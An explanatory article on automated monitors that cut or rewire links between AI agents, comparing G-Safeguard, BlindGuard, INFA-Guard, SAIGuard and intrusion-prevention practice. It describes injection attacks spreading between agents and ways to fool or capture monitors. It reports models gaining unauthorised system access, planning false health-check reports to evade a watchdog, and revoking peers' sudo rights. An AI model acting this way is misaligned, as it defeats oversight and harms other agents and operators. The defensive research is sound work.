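# Automated Monitors That Can Change Who Communicates with Whom

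## What it means for a monitor to change who can communicate

An automated monitor is a program that watches other programs or machines and checks whether they are working correctly. Many monitors only report what they find, by writing to a log or paging an engineer. Others can act on the system, and some of those can change its topology, meaning the pattern of who can send messages to whom. Operators of computer networks and database clusters have used such monitors for decades to shut out intruders and move work off failed machines. Researchers and companies are now building them for teams of AI agents, where the monitor is often an AI model too.

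*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework for the Australian government, defines an AI agent as a large language model with software around it that runs in a loop. The model plans a step, acts through a tool, observes the outcome and repeats. Several agents make a team once one agent's behaviour can depend on another's.

### A small team and its monitor

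Suppose four agents are building a piece of software. A planner assigns work to a reader and a coder. The reader looks things up on the web and passes what it finds to the coder, the coder sends finished code to a tester, and the tester reports back to the planner. The team can be drawn as a directed graph, with a point for each agent and an arrow for each permitted direction of messages. This graph has five arrows out of a possible twelve, because each of the four agents could write to the other three. For $n$ agents, the possible number is $n(n-1)$. A monitor outside the team receives a copy of every message.

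Suppose the reader opens a web page containing a hidden instruction, such as to copy the project's passwords into the finished program. If every agent passes the instruction on, it reaches the coder after one message, the tester after two and the planner after three, and the planner then sends it out again with the next round of work. A monitor that can only raise an alarm flags the reader's first message but can't stop it. If the person on duty needs ten minutes to respond and the agents exchange a message every few seconds, the instruction will have reached all three agents long before the person acts. A monitor that can cut links removes the one from the reader to the coder before the message goes through, so the planner, coder and tester can keep working together without receiving the instruction.

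Suppose instead that the monitor misjudges some harmless code and cuts off the coder, which removes three of the five links. The tester then has nothing to test. The planner can still send questions to the reader, but the reader can't send its answers to anyone, so all work stops. If the monitor could only raise an alarm, the same mistake would have wasted a few minutes of someone's time.

*A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (Akhbari, 2026) represents the permitted links as a set $\Lambda$. A message from agent $i$ to agent $j$ can travel only if the link $(i, j)$ is in $\Lambda$. Cutting a link removes one pair from $\Lambda$, and completely isolating agent $k$ removes every pair that contains $k$. The paper also separates the shape of a topology (which links exist) from control over it (who picks the link that carries the next message). In a star-shaped team, either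 the hub can choose every speaker or the members can choose for themselves, so a diagram of the links doesn't show who controls them.

Cutting a message link does not necessarily close every channel between two agents, and it does not remove their tools. Reid and colleagues count as a link any channel through which one agent affects another, including a folder that both can read and write. If the reader and the coder share such a folder, they can still communicate through it after the monitor deletes the message link between them. Akhbari lists an agent's permitted operations separately from its links, and an agent can have one without the other. In Glia, a pair of agents that designs software for running AI models, the supervisor can send messages but may not use any tools. By contrast, our isolated reader can no longer write to its teammates, but it can still post to the web until somebody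 also takes away its browser.

### The powers a monitor can hold

The table lists a monitor's powers over communication in order from nearly harmless to very dangerous, using the four-agent team as the example.

| Power | What a mistake costs | Whether anyone can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | The monitor misses the hidden instruction, or its store of everyone's messages leaks | A miss changes nothing in the team; nobody can recall a leak |
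| Alert | A person investigates a false alarm | Yes, though that person may take the next alarm less seriously |
| Hold a message | The coder waits for material it needs | Yes, by releasing the message; the lost time stays lost |
| Isolate a member | The team loses that member's work and whatever depends on it | The links are easy to restore, the missed messages and the decisions made without them less so |
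| Reroute | Messages reach a member that cannot handle them or should not see them | In part; somebody has to reconcile the work that went to two places |
| Add links or members | A bad instruction gains a new path, or a new agent starts life with a compromised agent's files and permissions | In part; removing the link leaves behind whatever crossed it |
| Change the rules for all of these | Every later decision goes wrong in the same way | Only if somebody outside the monitor can still restore the old rules |

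Holding a message leaves the graph unchanged. Isolation is the first power in the table that alters it, and every power from there on is a form of rewiring. Akhbari draws a similar line between routing, which chooses who acts next, and what the paper calls meta-control, which changes the system's structure during a run. Meta-control covers adding and retiring agents, granting and revoking operations, and replacing the control policy. In this scheme, adding or retiring a single agent changes the set of agents, their permissions and their links all at once. But the table's order is only a rough guide to danger, because a long enough hold on an agent's only link amounts to isolation, and rerouting one trivial message does less damage than isolating the coder.

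Alerts depend on people to review them, and the evidence suggests that people do not always do this well. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, can ask its user for permission before it acts. Users approved about 93% of those requests, according to the news site Forkast, which treats the figure as a sign of fatigue. Specialists have the same trouble. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), human reviewers wrongly dismissed some alarms that automated monitors had raised about flawed training tasks, and the tasks stayed in use longer than they should have.

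That is one argument for letting the monitor act. Claude Code has an automatic mode in which a classifier, a model that sorts actions into acceptable and unacceptable, takes over approvals. According to Anthropic, this mode catches roughly 83% of overeager actions before they run. Forkast reports that it wrongly stops only about 0.4% of harmless commands. At that rate, a team that issued 100,000 harmless commands would have 400 of them stopped, which is tolerable when the agent can try another way or ask. If the monitor isolated agents with the same error rate, the team would suffer 400 wrongful disconnections.

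Isolating an agent late also does less good than it seems to. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a September review of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, stress the difference between containing an attack and recovering from it. Suppose the coder has already saved the hidden instruction in its notes when the monitor cuts off the reader. The coder still has the instruction and will act on it tomorrow. To recover, somebody has to trace every copy, including those in files, credentials and any new agents started from the coder's state, and then check that the system is sound again. Yang and colleagues found that researchers test recovery less directly than prevention or containment.

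### Why anyone grants the power

The main reason is speed. Reid and colleagues warn that a failure can cascade through a team of agents faster than a person can step in, and that oversight gets overwhelmed if it assumes problems escalate at a human pace. Lee and Tiwari showed that one compromised agent can pass malicious instructions to others through ordinary messages. Citing their work, Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026) write in *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* that how fast the compromise spreads depends on network structure, routing rules and shared memory, and that rolling it back is much harder than with a single agent. If repair is that hard, the first few messages matter a great deal, and a person will usually miss them.

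The largest agent teams now produce more text than any person could follow. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic set 1,000 agents, one leading and 999 helping, to write a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that a computer can check step by step. No researcher steered the work, though the software around the agents sent the lead 19 automatic reminders of the time remaining. The team finished in 28.7 hours and produced a third as much text as an earlier version of the project, which produced roughly 6 billion tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The team therefore wrote about 2 billion tokens, or some 19,000 per second, while a person reads perhaps five per second.

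Each agent in this team ran in a sandbox, a sealed virtual machine without internet access, and could reach anything outside only through a pipe to a gateway. The gateway passed requests to the Claude model, a shared store of code, and a shared database where the agents claimed tasks and left notes. Almost any agent could influence any other through the database, and a thousand agents have 999,000 possible one-way links. But the network itself was a star with the gateway at its centre, and whoever controls such a gateway can cut off any agent by refusing its requests. Isolation would be easy to build there, but a fault in the gateway could cut off every agent.

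Anthropic supervised the run with a classifier that checked every shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system) and file edit before it ran, and an offline monitor that reviewed each action. In the table's terms, the classifier could hold and the offline monitor could observe. But the agents reached the shared database through the shell, so holding a shell command can also stop a message to the rest of the team.

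Anthropic has gone further with a classifier that looks for attempts to probe or escape a test environment. The company built it after three incidents in which Claude models under evaluation gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic says that when the classifier flags an attempt, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human. Ending the task removes the agent altogether. When a lone model is being tested, a false alarm wastes one test run, which is well worth accepting for the protection. For the coder in the four-agent team, a false alarm would do the same harm as isolation.

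These arrangements are still unusual. Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026 and found that few had deliberately connected agents into teams, apart from coding tools that start worker agents for subtasks. In many customer-facing systems only one agent is active at a time, so a monitor that can change links would have little to do. One trial they mention is close to the dangerous end of the table. Telstra, the Australian telephone company, tested agents that detect a network outage and move critical applications to healthy hardware without waiting for a person.

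Cutting links is also the wrong remedy for many failures in agent teams. Reid and colleagues cite a count in which about one failure in three comes from miscoordination, such as one agent withholding information or another guessing when it should have asked. Teams with that problem need better communication. Reid and colleagues first recommend a fixed format for handovers, so that an empty field prompts a question. The case for a monitor that changes links therefore depends on the failures that spread between agents.

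### Four risks

Wrongful isolation is the disconnection of a harmless member because of a false positive. In a large team, even a small false-positive rate can isolate many harmless members. Suppose five of 1,000 agents are compromised, and a monitor catches all five but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It disconnects about 15 agents, ten of them harmless. If it repeats the check every hour for 28 hours and its errors are independent, it will disconnect about a quarter of the harmless agents at least once. These numbers are invented, but the same arithmetic applies to any rare threat.

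A more accurate monitor would reduce that risk but not the risk of capture, in which an attacker gains the use of the monitor's powers. The attacker may take over the monitor itself, or may feed it false observations so that it works exactly as designed but cuts off whomever the attacker chooses. AI agents can already produce such false observations. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three copies of the same model were each told to rewrite the same program in a different language, without knowing at first about the others. One copy planned to make its version report a rival's language in a health check, so that the rival's watchdog program would leave it running. That false report was meant to keep a monitor from acting, but an attacker could use the same method to make a monitor act.

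The same experiment is relevant to self-serving change, which is rewiring that improves the monitor's own position or score rather than the safety of the system. In many runs, one agent ended the conflict by locking the others' accounts or removing their administrator rights. One model considered this in its reasoning: "Since I have root, I could revoke u2 and u3's sudo access." (Root is full control of a machine, and sudo is the right to borrow it.) Mythos 5, one of the models tested, ended 98% of its 120 runs in a truce, but Anthropic notes that models of its class often locked the others out first and made peace afterwards. None of these agents was a monitor, and they had contradictory orders. The experiment shows that models will cut a peer's access to get their own task done, but it did not test whether a model whose task is oversight would do the same.

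A monitor can make a self-serving change without any hostile motive. If it is scored on how few attacks get through, it can reach a perfect score by cutting every link. Akhbari describes the general problem that an automated system optimises a score somebody can compute, and that score can drift away from the quality it is meant to measure.

Oversight concentration is the gathering of observation, judgment and enforcement in one component, so that its failure affects everyone. The monitor in the four-agent team is a small example, since it reads every message, decides which are harmful and cuts the links. If it goes wrong, no other part of the team can notice. Concentration makes the other three risks worse, and it is hard to avoid because it has a real benefit. Yang and colleagues point out that a monitor with a wider view detects more and traces blame better, but can also gather sensitive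 information and control in one place. Human organisations often respond with separation of duties, which divides a sensitive action among several parties so that none can complete it alone.

### What to ask of any defence

Yang and colleagues propose five questions for judging a defence of a multi-agent system, which the four-agent team can illustrate. The first, path target, is which route from attacker to harm the defence interrupts. Cutting the link from reader to coder closes one route but may leave another open through a shared folder. The next, observation, is what the monitor can see. If it reads messages but never the coder's notes, it cannot detect an instruction written in those notes.

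Intervention covers what the monitor can change and when. Timing is important because stopping a message before delivery may prevent a change to shared memory that is difficult to reverse. The trust boundary is everything that must remain uncompromised for the defence to work, such as complete logs or authentic identities. If the monitor can rewire communication, the boundary includes the monitor itself. Yang and colleagues warn that changes in membership or routing during a run can invalidate the boundary, so rewiring can also undermine the defence's own assumptions. Recovery covers what anyone can still repair once the defence has failed.

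The review is less helpful on how often monitors themselves fail, because few people have studied this. Yang and colleagues sort attacks into eight recurring paths, one of which is interference with shared resources and the control plane, the part of a system that decides how messages are routed. They list eleven works as primary evidence for the spread of malicious influence between agents, but only one for the control plane. That work studies an attack called CORBA, in which blocking behaviour spreads from agent to agent, and does not test an attacker using a monitor's power over links. Yang and colleagues suggest that central control may improve visibility while increasing the damage from a control-plane failure, but they describe systematic evidence on such failures as limited.

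Existing tests also provide little evidence about the more dangerous powers. Yang and colleagues examined 44 works whose main purpose is to evaluate security in multi-agent systems. In 42 of them, the team's membership is fixed before the run begins, and the other two allow limited creation of new agents under a single administrator. Almost no published test therefore covers a monitor that adds members or readmits one it has removed. Only 16 of the 44 works evaluate a defence as well as an attack. Results are also hard to compare across studies, because the 13 that compute an attack success rate count different events, so 60% in one may not mean the same thing as 60% in another. Cutting links is easier to test than changing the membership, because the members can stay the same. The defences in the review that monitor the graph of messages include G-Safeguard, which cuts links between AI agents.

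## G-Safeguard, a monitor that cuts links between AI agents

*G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, February 2025) describes a monitor that reads what a team of AI agents writes, estimates which agents an attacker has compromised, and stops those agents from sending messages to the rest. Researchers have since compared at least four defences of their own with it in tests.

The teams in these experiments mostly answer questions in rounds. In each round, every agent reads the question and the messages it receives, then writes a reply. After the last round, the team settles on one answer, for example by majority vote. G-Safeguard runs at the end of each round.

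### How G-Safeguard chooses the links to cut

G-Safeguard first converts everything each agent has written so far into an embedding, a list of numbers computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It does the same for the messages sent over each link. This produces a graph of the team with an embedding for every agent and every link.

A graph neural network then updates the numbers at each point in this graph by mixing in numbers from the points that link to it. After one update, an agent's numbers also reflect what the agents linked to it wrote, and after two, what those agents had received. An agent that sounds normal on its own can therefore still look suspicious in context. The network uses the final numbers to calculate the probability that each agent is compromised.

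G-Safeguard flags the agents at high risk and edits the links for the next round:

$$\Lambda'_{t+1} = \Lambda_{t+1} \setminus \{(i,j) : i \in F_t\}$$

As before, $\Lambda$ is the set of permitted links and $(i,j)$ is the link from agent $i$ to agent $j$. Round $t$ has just ended, so $\Lambda_{t+1}$ is the set of links planned for the next round, and $\Lambda'_{t+1}$ is what remains of it after the cut. The set $F_t$ contains the agents that the detector has flagged, and is only an estimate of which agents are compromised. The set in braces contains every link that starts at a flagged agent, and the backslash removes those links from $\Lambda_{t+1}$.

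G-Safeguard removes only the links that start at a flagged agent. The agent can no longer send messages to other agents, but it still receives them and keeps its tools. Wang and colleagues give no procedure for readmitting an agent after a mistake.

To train the network, the researchers needed conversations with known attackers, so they wrote the attackers' instructions themselves. In a prompt injection, some agents were told to argue for a wrong answer. In a tool attack, an agent took an instruction hidden in a tool's output and passed it on. In a memory attack, an agent had false material in its memory and tried to convince the others of it. All the agents in the training conversations ran on one small model, GPT-4o-mini.

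### The first results

Wang and colleagues tested four topologies (chain, tree, star and random) and five models. Their attack success rate is the share of agents that behave maliciously or incorrectly. Because it includes ordinary mistakes, it can be well above zero before the agents exchange any messages.

In tests of larger teams, the monitor helped most with 65 agents. After three rounds, attack success was 50.77% without the monitor and 11.54% with it, although the detector had been trained only on teams of eight. With 20, 35, 50 and 80 agents, attack success was between 22% and 27% without the monitor and at most 3.5% with it. The monitor also helped some smaller teams a lot. In a star network of DeepSeek-V3 agents answering commonsense questions, it reduced attack success from 74.37% to 29.06%, close to the 24.68% error rate before any discussion.

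The monitor had much less harm to prevent on school mathematics. In a chain of GPT-4o agents with no defence, the rate fell from 14.16% to 10.83% over three rounds of discussion, even with attackers present, presumably because the agents corrected one another. The links that spread false answers also carry corrections, so a monitor that cuts links can block both.

Attack success rose in some settings. For tool attacks on teams of Claude 3.5 Haiku agents, it rose in all four topologies, for example from 16.67% to 25.00% in a star and from 20.83% to 29.16% in a chain. It also rose from 47.37% to 50.87% in a tree of DeepSeek-V3 agents. For DeepSeek-V3 agents in a chain, the paper's main results show no change, but its detailed results show a rise from 42.67% to 50.88%.

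Wang and colleagues do not explain these increases. The samples were probably small. The percentages for Claude in a star are all consistent with a total of 120 agent replies, which would make the rise there ten replies. But chance is a less convincing explanation because the rate rose in all four topologies. Perhaps the detector, which was trained on a different model's conversations, cut off honest agents whose replies would have steered the others away from the hidden instruction. Checking this would require knowing which agents it cut off.

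All five models date from 2024 and are far weaker than the agents companies run today. The attackers were also crude. In the mathematics test, they were told to contradict their teammates even when the teammates were right, which is easier to spot than a subtle lie.

### One wrongful cut among eight agents

If the detector mistakenly flags one agent in a team of eight honest agents, how much the team loses depends on its topology. The last column of the table counts the pairs in which one agent can no longer reach the other, directly or through intermediaries.

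| Topology | Agent silenced | Links removed | Sender-receiver pairs cut off |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-way chain | The fourth | 1 of 7 | 16 of 28 |
| Fully connected | Any | 7 of 56 | 7 of 56 |
| Star | An outer agent | 1 of 14 | 7 of 56 |
| Star | The hub | 7 of 14 | 49 of 56 |

In the eight-agent chain, each agent writes to the next. Information from an agent can reach everyone further along, which gives $7+6+5+4+3+2+1 = 28$ pairs of sender and receiver. Silencing agent 4 removes only one link, but it breaks $4 \times 4 = 16$ paths because the first four agents need that link to reach the last four. Silencing agent $k$ in a chain of $n$ breaks $k(n-k)$ paths, so wrongly silencing an agent does the most damage in the middle of the chain and none at the very end.

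In the fully connected team, the same mistake removes seven links, but the other seven agents can still write to one another, so the team loses only the silenced agent's messages. In the star, if the monitor silences the hub, the other seven agents receive no messages. They can still write to the hub, but it can't reply. A monitor's error rate is therefore a poor guide to the harm it does unless one also knows where in the graph the errors occur.

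The harm also depends on whether the agents are interchangeable. If all eight are answering the same quiz question, the other seven can still answer it when one is silenced. But if the silenced agent is the only one that has read the customer's requirements, the others may build the wrong product.

### How often honest agents lose their links

The G-Safeguard paper does not report a false-positive rate. It reports that the monitor recognised attackers with over 80% accuracy in teams whose members play different roles, but this figure doesn't show how many honest members were silenced. The best evidence on false positives comes from a competing monitor, *BlindGuard* (Miao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which was designed to work without examples of attacks. BlindGuard trains only on normal conversations, some of which it distorts by adding random noise to the embeddings. It learns to place normal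 agents close together and distorted ones far away. In use, it gives an agent a higher score the less similar its embedding is, on average, to those of the other agents.

Miao and colleagues compromised exactly three agents in every test and had each detector flag exactly three. Every attacker that a detector missed therefore cost an honest agent its links. They measured detection with a score called AUC, on which 100% is perfect and 50% is no better than chance. Their description suggests that they calculated it from the three flags. If so, and if the team had eight members, as is usual in these experiments, the number $m$ of honest agents wrongly flagged follows from

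$$\text{AUC} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\left(1-\tfrac{m}{3}\right)+\left(1-\tfrac{m}{5}\right)\right] = 1-\tfrac{4m}{15}.$$

The term with $m/3$ is the share of the three attackers that the monitor catches, and the term with $m/5$ is the share of the five honest agents that it leaves alone.

G-Safeguard's AUC was at least 93.78% on the kinds of attack it had trained on. By this formula, it silenced fewer than one honest agent in twenty. Miao and colleagues then trained it on prompt injections and tested it on memory attacks. Its AUC fell to between 59.56% and 64.00%, which implies that it silenced about 1.4 or 1.5 of the five honest agents on a typical question. BlindGuard scored between 73.33% and 78.67% on the same test, which implies that it silenced 0.8 to 1.0 honest agents. These estimates are derived from published scores, but they suggest that a detector facing an unfamiliar attack wrongly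 silences roughly a sixth to a third of a team's honest members.

Real operators do not know how many of their agents are compromised. With no attackers present, a rule that always flags three agents would silence three honest ones. Miao and colleagues also tried a version of BlindGuard that flags any agent whose score exceeds a fixed threshold. It did about as well as the three-agent rule in chains and trees but worse in stars, where attack success under prompt injection was 27% instead of 22%.

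BlindGuard flagged some honest agents because their answers didn't resemble the others. For example, when asked for the chance that a boy would have to hand in his homework, some honest agents gave only a calculation or brought in an extra assumption. BlindGuard also missed some attackers that stayed on topic and added plausible caveats. Because it measures how unusual an agent is, it could regularly flag a good specialist on a team of generalists.

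In another case, BlindGuard wrongly flagged the honest hub of a star network. An attacker at the edge had already sent the hub a false answer, and silencing the hub kept that answer from spreading. Miao and colleagues present this as an example of how topology affects a defence, but the attack failed because silencing the hub stopped all communication between the agents.

Miao and colleagues also ran teams with no attackers, to see whether the monitors disrupt normal work. Without a monitor, the teams correctly answered 90.0% of one set of questions and all of another. With G-Safeguard or BlindGuard, accuracy changed by at most 1.7 percentage points, which would be one question in 60. They conclude that BlindGuard can run without significantly disrupting a team. That conclusion holds for quizzes, where the agents all do the same job and most would have been right alone, but the results are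 weak evidence about a team with one planner, one coder and one tester.

### Replacing agents and holding messages

Silencing an attacker does not correct the agents it has already persuaded. *INFA-GUARD* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) calls these agents infected, meaning they began with a right answer and later switched to a wrong one. In one experiment, attack success after three rounds was 11% higher for memory attacks and 30% higher for tool attacks when the defence dealt only with the attackers than when it also dealt with the infected agents.

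INFA-Guard therefore estimates how likely each agent is to be an attacker and how likely it is to be infected. It replaces each supposed attacker with a copy of the agent it estimates is least likely to be an attacker, including that agent's model, role, memory and tools. It uses a language model to rewrite infected agents' replies. It leaves all the links in place. In random topologies of GPT-4o-mini agents, tool attacks succeeded 67.5% of the time with no defence, 13.1% with G-Safeguard and 2.1% with INFA-Guard. For memory attacks, the figures were 38.3%, 18.0% and 6.1%. On mathematics, INFA-Guard and G-Safeguard tied.

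Part of this gain may come from the rewriting model rather than from detection. That model was GPT-4o, which is stronger than GPT-4o-mini, and it was instructed to give the correct answer. Corrections from a stronger model improve a group's answers whether or not the attacker has been identified. However, INFA-Guard also beat G-Safeguard in most tests where the agents used a larger model, Qwen3-235B.

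Replacing an agent is more dangerous than silencing it. If the supposedly trustworthy agent is compromised, INFA-Guard creates more copies of it. In a team of specialists, replacing the coder with a copy of the tester would also leave nobody to write code.

INFA-Guard also uses an agent's neighbours to decide whether to flag it. Zhou and colleagues reason that an infection must come from a linked agent. When the detector finds an infected agent with no flagged neighbour, it may dismiss the finding as a false positive. Otherwise it flags the most suspicious-looking neighbour. But an honest agent can abandon a right answer on its own, and the rule could then flag an innocent neighbour. Zhou and colleagues do not report how INFA-Guard behaves in a team with no attackers.

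Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAIGuard*, object that all of these monitors act too late. If a compromised agent has already leaked a password through a tool, silencing it won't bring the password back. SAIGuard, which they released in June 2026, holds each message before delivery and estimates what the message would do to the team. It adds the message to a simplified model of the team and lets a graph neural network spread the effect, with each update standing in for one round of discussion. A second network, trained only on attack-free conversations, then tries to reconstruct the result. The reconstruction is poor when the result looks unlike normal conversation, and SAIGuard flags the message if the error exceeds

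$$\tau = \text{median} + k \times 1.4826 \times \text{MAD}.$$

The median is that of the errors in normal conversations, and MAD, the median absolute deviation, is their typical distance from it. Multiplying MAD by 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation when the errors follow a bell curve. Shi and colleagues set $k$ to 3, so on a bell curve about 0.13% of harmless errors would exceed the limit. In a team of eight, SAIGuard runs nine checks, one for each agent and one for the whole team, so it would stop up to about 1.2% of harmless messages. The real rate is probably higher, because squared errors of this kind tend to have a longer tail than a bell curve.

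SAIGuard blocks any message from outside that it flags. If somebody has tampered with a message between two honest agents, SAIGuard discards it and prompts the sender to write it again, so a false alarm there adds one extra message. On memory attacks, about one in 60 flagged messages was harmless, though the proportion would be much higher where attacks are rare.

Averaged over four kinds of attack and four topologies, attack success was 34.62% with no defence, 20.29% with BlindGuard, 17.36% with G-Safeguard and 5.37% with SAIGuard. In the same order, the teams' accuracy was 63.78%, 76.07%, 79.52% and 89.83%. Shi and colleagues take this as support for their view that isolating agents makes a team less useful. But when SAIGuard detects malicious instructions to an agent, the experiment replaces them with harmless ones, so the attacker goes back to honest work. A team with three attackers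 ends up with eight useful members, while G-Safeguard leaves five at best. The comparison shows that repairing a compromised agent is better than silencing it, but it does not measure the harm of silencing an honest agent.

### A guardian that can only end the run

A monitor could also stop the whole run instead of cutting links. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harmful Behaviors* (Nöther, Singla and Radanovic, 2025) tested this with five simulated teams, which planned trips, ran errands for a user, wrote financial articles, wrote software or held debates. In each test, one hostile agent tried to get another to do something harmful, such as deleting the user's files. A guardian agent read the messages between the other agents and ended the run immediately if it detected hostile behaviour.

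The guardian reduced attack success by 63% of its former level in teams running on Mistral-Nemo, by 55% with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and by only 27% with GPT-4.1.

To see how the guardian affected harmless runs, Nöther and colleagues ran each team 500 times without any hostile agent and had a language model grade the quality of the plans. The average was 3.56 out of 5 without the guardian and 3.67 with it, which is not a significant difference. If the guardian had often ended harmless runs, the average should have fallen. Most of these teams divide their work among specialists, so this test is better evidence than a quiz of how much harm false alarms do. But rare failures would barely change the average. If the guardian ruined one harmless run in a hundred, lowering that run's grade from 3.6 to 1, the average would drop by less than 0.03.

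A wrongful stop loses the whole run in any topology, while a wrongful cut in a fully connected team loses one agent's contribution. But everyone notices a wrongful stop, and somebody can restart the team. After a wrongful cut, the team still delivers an answer, and the person who receives it may never learn that a key agent was silenced. The guardian's crude power to stop the run therefore looks safer to grant for short tasks that are easy to repeat, but much worse for a day-long run with a thousand agents.

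### Scoring agents by their effect on the answer

G-Safeguard and its successors look for agents that sound wrong. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Multi-Agent Systems Against Corruptions via Node Contribution Backpropagation*, look instead at how each agent influenced the team's final answer. They first released their method in October 2025, and it needs no training. A language model outside the team rates every message by how the recipient responded, with 1 if the recipient built on it, 0 if it made little difference and −1 if the recipient contradicted it. In the last round, an agent scores +1 if it agrees with the team's answer and −1 if it doesn't. The method then works backwards one round at a time:

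$$S(C_i) = \frac{1}{k_i}\sum_{j} g_{ij}\,S(C_j)$$

Here $S(C_i)$ is the score of agent $i$ in one round, $k_i$ is the number of agents it wrote to, $g_{ij}$ is the rating of its message to agent $j$, and $S(C_j)$ is agent $j$'s score in the following round. An agent scores highly if it influenced agents that went on to influence the answer. The method averages each agent's scores over the rounds and compares the averages. If an agent's average differs from the others' by at least 1.5, out of a possible 2, the method removes all of that agent's outgoing messages.

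With five GPT-4o agents answering exam questions as equals, accuracy was 88.4% with no attack and 76.3% under attack. G-Safeguard raised it to 83.7%, and contribution scoring raised it to 85.4%. When attackers copied other agents' messages with small changes of meaning, G-Safeguard's detection accuracy fell to 81–83%, while contribution scoring stayed above 90%. When Wu and colleagues varied the links and the attackers' identities over time, the competing defences lost about 3% on average and their own contribution scoring lost nothing. Wang and colleagues had only supposed that G-Safeguard would cope with changing topologies.

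The scoring method can silence an honest agent that has the right answer. Suppose four of the five agents make the same honest mistake and the fifth is right from the start. The four agree with one another and with the final answer, so each scores +1 in every round. The fifth disagrees with them every time, so it scores −1. Its average is 2 below theirs, which is well over the limit, so the method silences it.

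Whether an attacker exceeds the limit of 1.5 also depends on the size of the team and the number of attackers. If three attackers in a team of eight all score −1 and the five honest agents all score +1, each attacker differs by 2 from the five honest agents and by 0 from the other two attackers. The average difference is $10/7 \approx 1.43$, which is below the limit, so the method would flag nobody.

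### Attacks on the detector

Nearly all of these experiments attack the agents but not the monitor. Wang and colleagues, Zhou and colleagues, and Shi and colleagues report no attacks designed to deceive their detectors. Nöther and colleagues leave for future work attackers strong enough to break through the defences.

Miao and colleagues also tested two ways of misleading a detector with false observations. In one, a compromised agent behaved oddly on purpose, as a decoy, while its partners stayed subtle. Attack success in a star topology was 35.7% with no defence, 20.0% with G-Safeguard and 17.3% with BlindGuard. In the other, attackers imitated the reasoning of honest agents, and attack success under BlindGuard was between 20.67% and 27.67% depending on the topology. BlindGuard held up reasonably well in both tests, but these attackers were only trying to keep their own links. Capture also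 includes tricking a monitor into cutting another agent's links. None of Miao and colleagues' tests has an attacker try to get an honest agent silenced, although a detector that looks for unusual agents seems open to this, because honest agents become the unusual ones once attackers have persuaded most of a team.

Wu and colleagues also tested their defence when the models that rate the messages were under attack. Those ratings are an obvious target because changing a rating from 1 to −1 reverses the sign of everything that flows back through that message.

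None of the experiments described here gives an attacker control of the program that edits the links. G-Safeguard's formula removes the outgoing links of every flagged agent, even if an attacker chose which agents to flag. In a fully connected team of eight with three compromised agents, flagging the five honest ones would remove 35 of the 56 links, and the remaining 21 would all start at a compromised agent.

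## Audits of intrusion prevention systems, which detect and block

Companies and governments have run security monitors on ordinary computer networks since the 1990s, and auditors have examined some of them closely. The audits give many figures on how many attacks the monitors recognise, but almost none on how much harmless traffic they block. The experiments on AI teams have a similar gap, because researchers rarely counted how often a monitor silenced an honest agent.

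### From reporting an attack to blocking it

Scarfone and Mell (2007), in *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)*, define intrusion detection as monitoring the events in a computer system or network and analysing them for signs of an attack or a breach of policy. An intrusion detection system does this automatically and reports what it finds. An intrusion prevention system has the same abilities and also tries to stop the attack. Administrators can usually turn off the prevention features so that the product only detects. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the guide as Special Publication 800-94. NIST released a draft revision in 2012 but later retired it, so the 2007 text remains the final version.

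A sensor usually has to be inline to block traffic, meaning that every packet (one of the small pieces in which networks carry data) must pass through it. A passive sensor receives only a copy of the traffic, while the original goes straight to its destination. It can still try to interrupt a connection by sending each end a message that appears to come from the other and asks to close it. But Scarfone and Mell note that this message often arrives too late, and they generally recommend inline sensors for organisations that want to block traffic. SAIGuard is inline in this sense, since it checks each message between AI agents before letting it through.

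An inline sensor can cause harm even when it classifies all traffic correctly. If it receives more traffic than it can analyse, it drops or delays traffic and everyone behind it loses service, whereas an overloaded passive sensor misses some attacks. Scarfone and Mell advise choosing sensors that respond to overload by letting some traffic through without full inspection or by dropping low-priority traffic first. An attacker can exploit these responses by overloading the sensor on purpose, either to get malicious traffic past it or to deprive other people of service.

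A prevention system has many of the powers that a monitor of AI agents could have. It can drop a single packet or end a connection. It can block everything from one account or network address, which isolates whoever uses it. It can make a firewall or router change its rules or move a compromised machine onto a quarantine network, which is a form of rerouting. It can also remove an infected attachment from an e-mail and deliver the rest. Scarfone and Mell also list blocking all access to the machine under attack. This stops the attack, but if the attacker wanted to take a shop's website offline, blocking all access has the same result.

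### Tuning before blocking

The simplest way to detect an attack is to compare traffic with signatures, which are patterns from known attacks. In Scarfone and Mell's example, a signature for an e-mail attachment named "freepics.exe" fails once the attacker renames the file "freepics2.exe". Anomaly detection instead compares traffic with a profile of normal activity, which the system builds over days or weeks. It can catch new attacks, but it often produces many false positives. For example, if a large monthly file transfer doesn't occur while the system is building its profile, it will later look like an attack. Among the monitors of AI teams, G-Safeguard is closer to signature matching and BlindGuard to anomaly detection.

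According to Scarfone and Mell, no system can eliminate both false positives and missed attacks, and reducing one usually increases the other. Many organisations choose to miss fewer attacks and accept more false positives, which their analysts then have to sort out. This is sensible when an analyst reviews each alert before anyone acts on it. If the system blocks automatically, a false positive can make a legitimate monthly transfer fail before the analyst opens the alert. Settings that work well for detection can therefore be wrong for the same product once somebody turns blocking on.

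Scarfone and Mell recommend introducing blocking gradually. Administrators should consider trying the system in a test environment first, then activate a few sensors on the real network with blocking disabled. Many false positives will be the same on every sensor, so fixing them on the first few keeps them from recurring as more are activated. Some products also have a simulation mode, which records each action the system would have taken without taking it. After studying these records, administrators can enable blocking for some kinds of alert and have the system only report the rest. They can also set thresholds, such as the number of failed connections allowed in a minute, and they should recheck these settings as the network changes.

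This advice is simple to follow and would suit a monitor of AI agents just as well. Its main weakness is that a trial covers only the traffic that occurs during it. A month in simulation mode will not show that the system would block the annual accounts if nobody sends them that month. Somebody also has to review the records and decide which simulated blocks would have been mistakes, which can be a lot of work.

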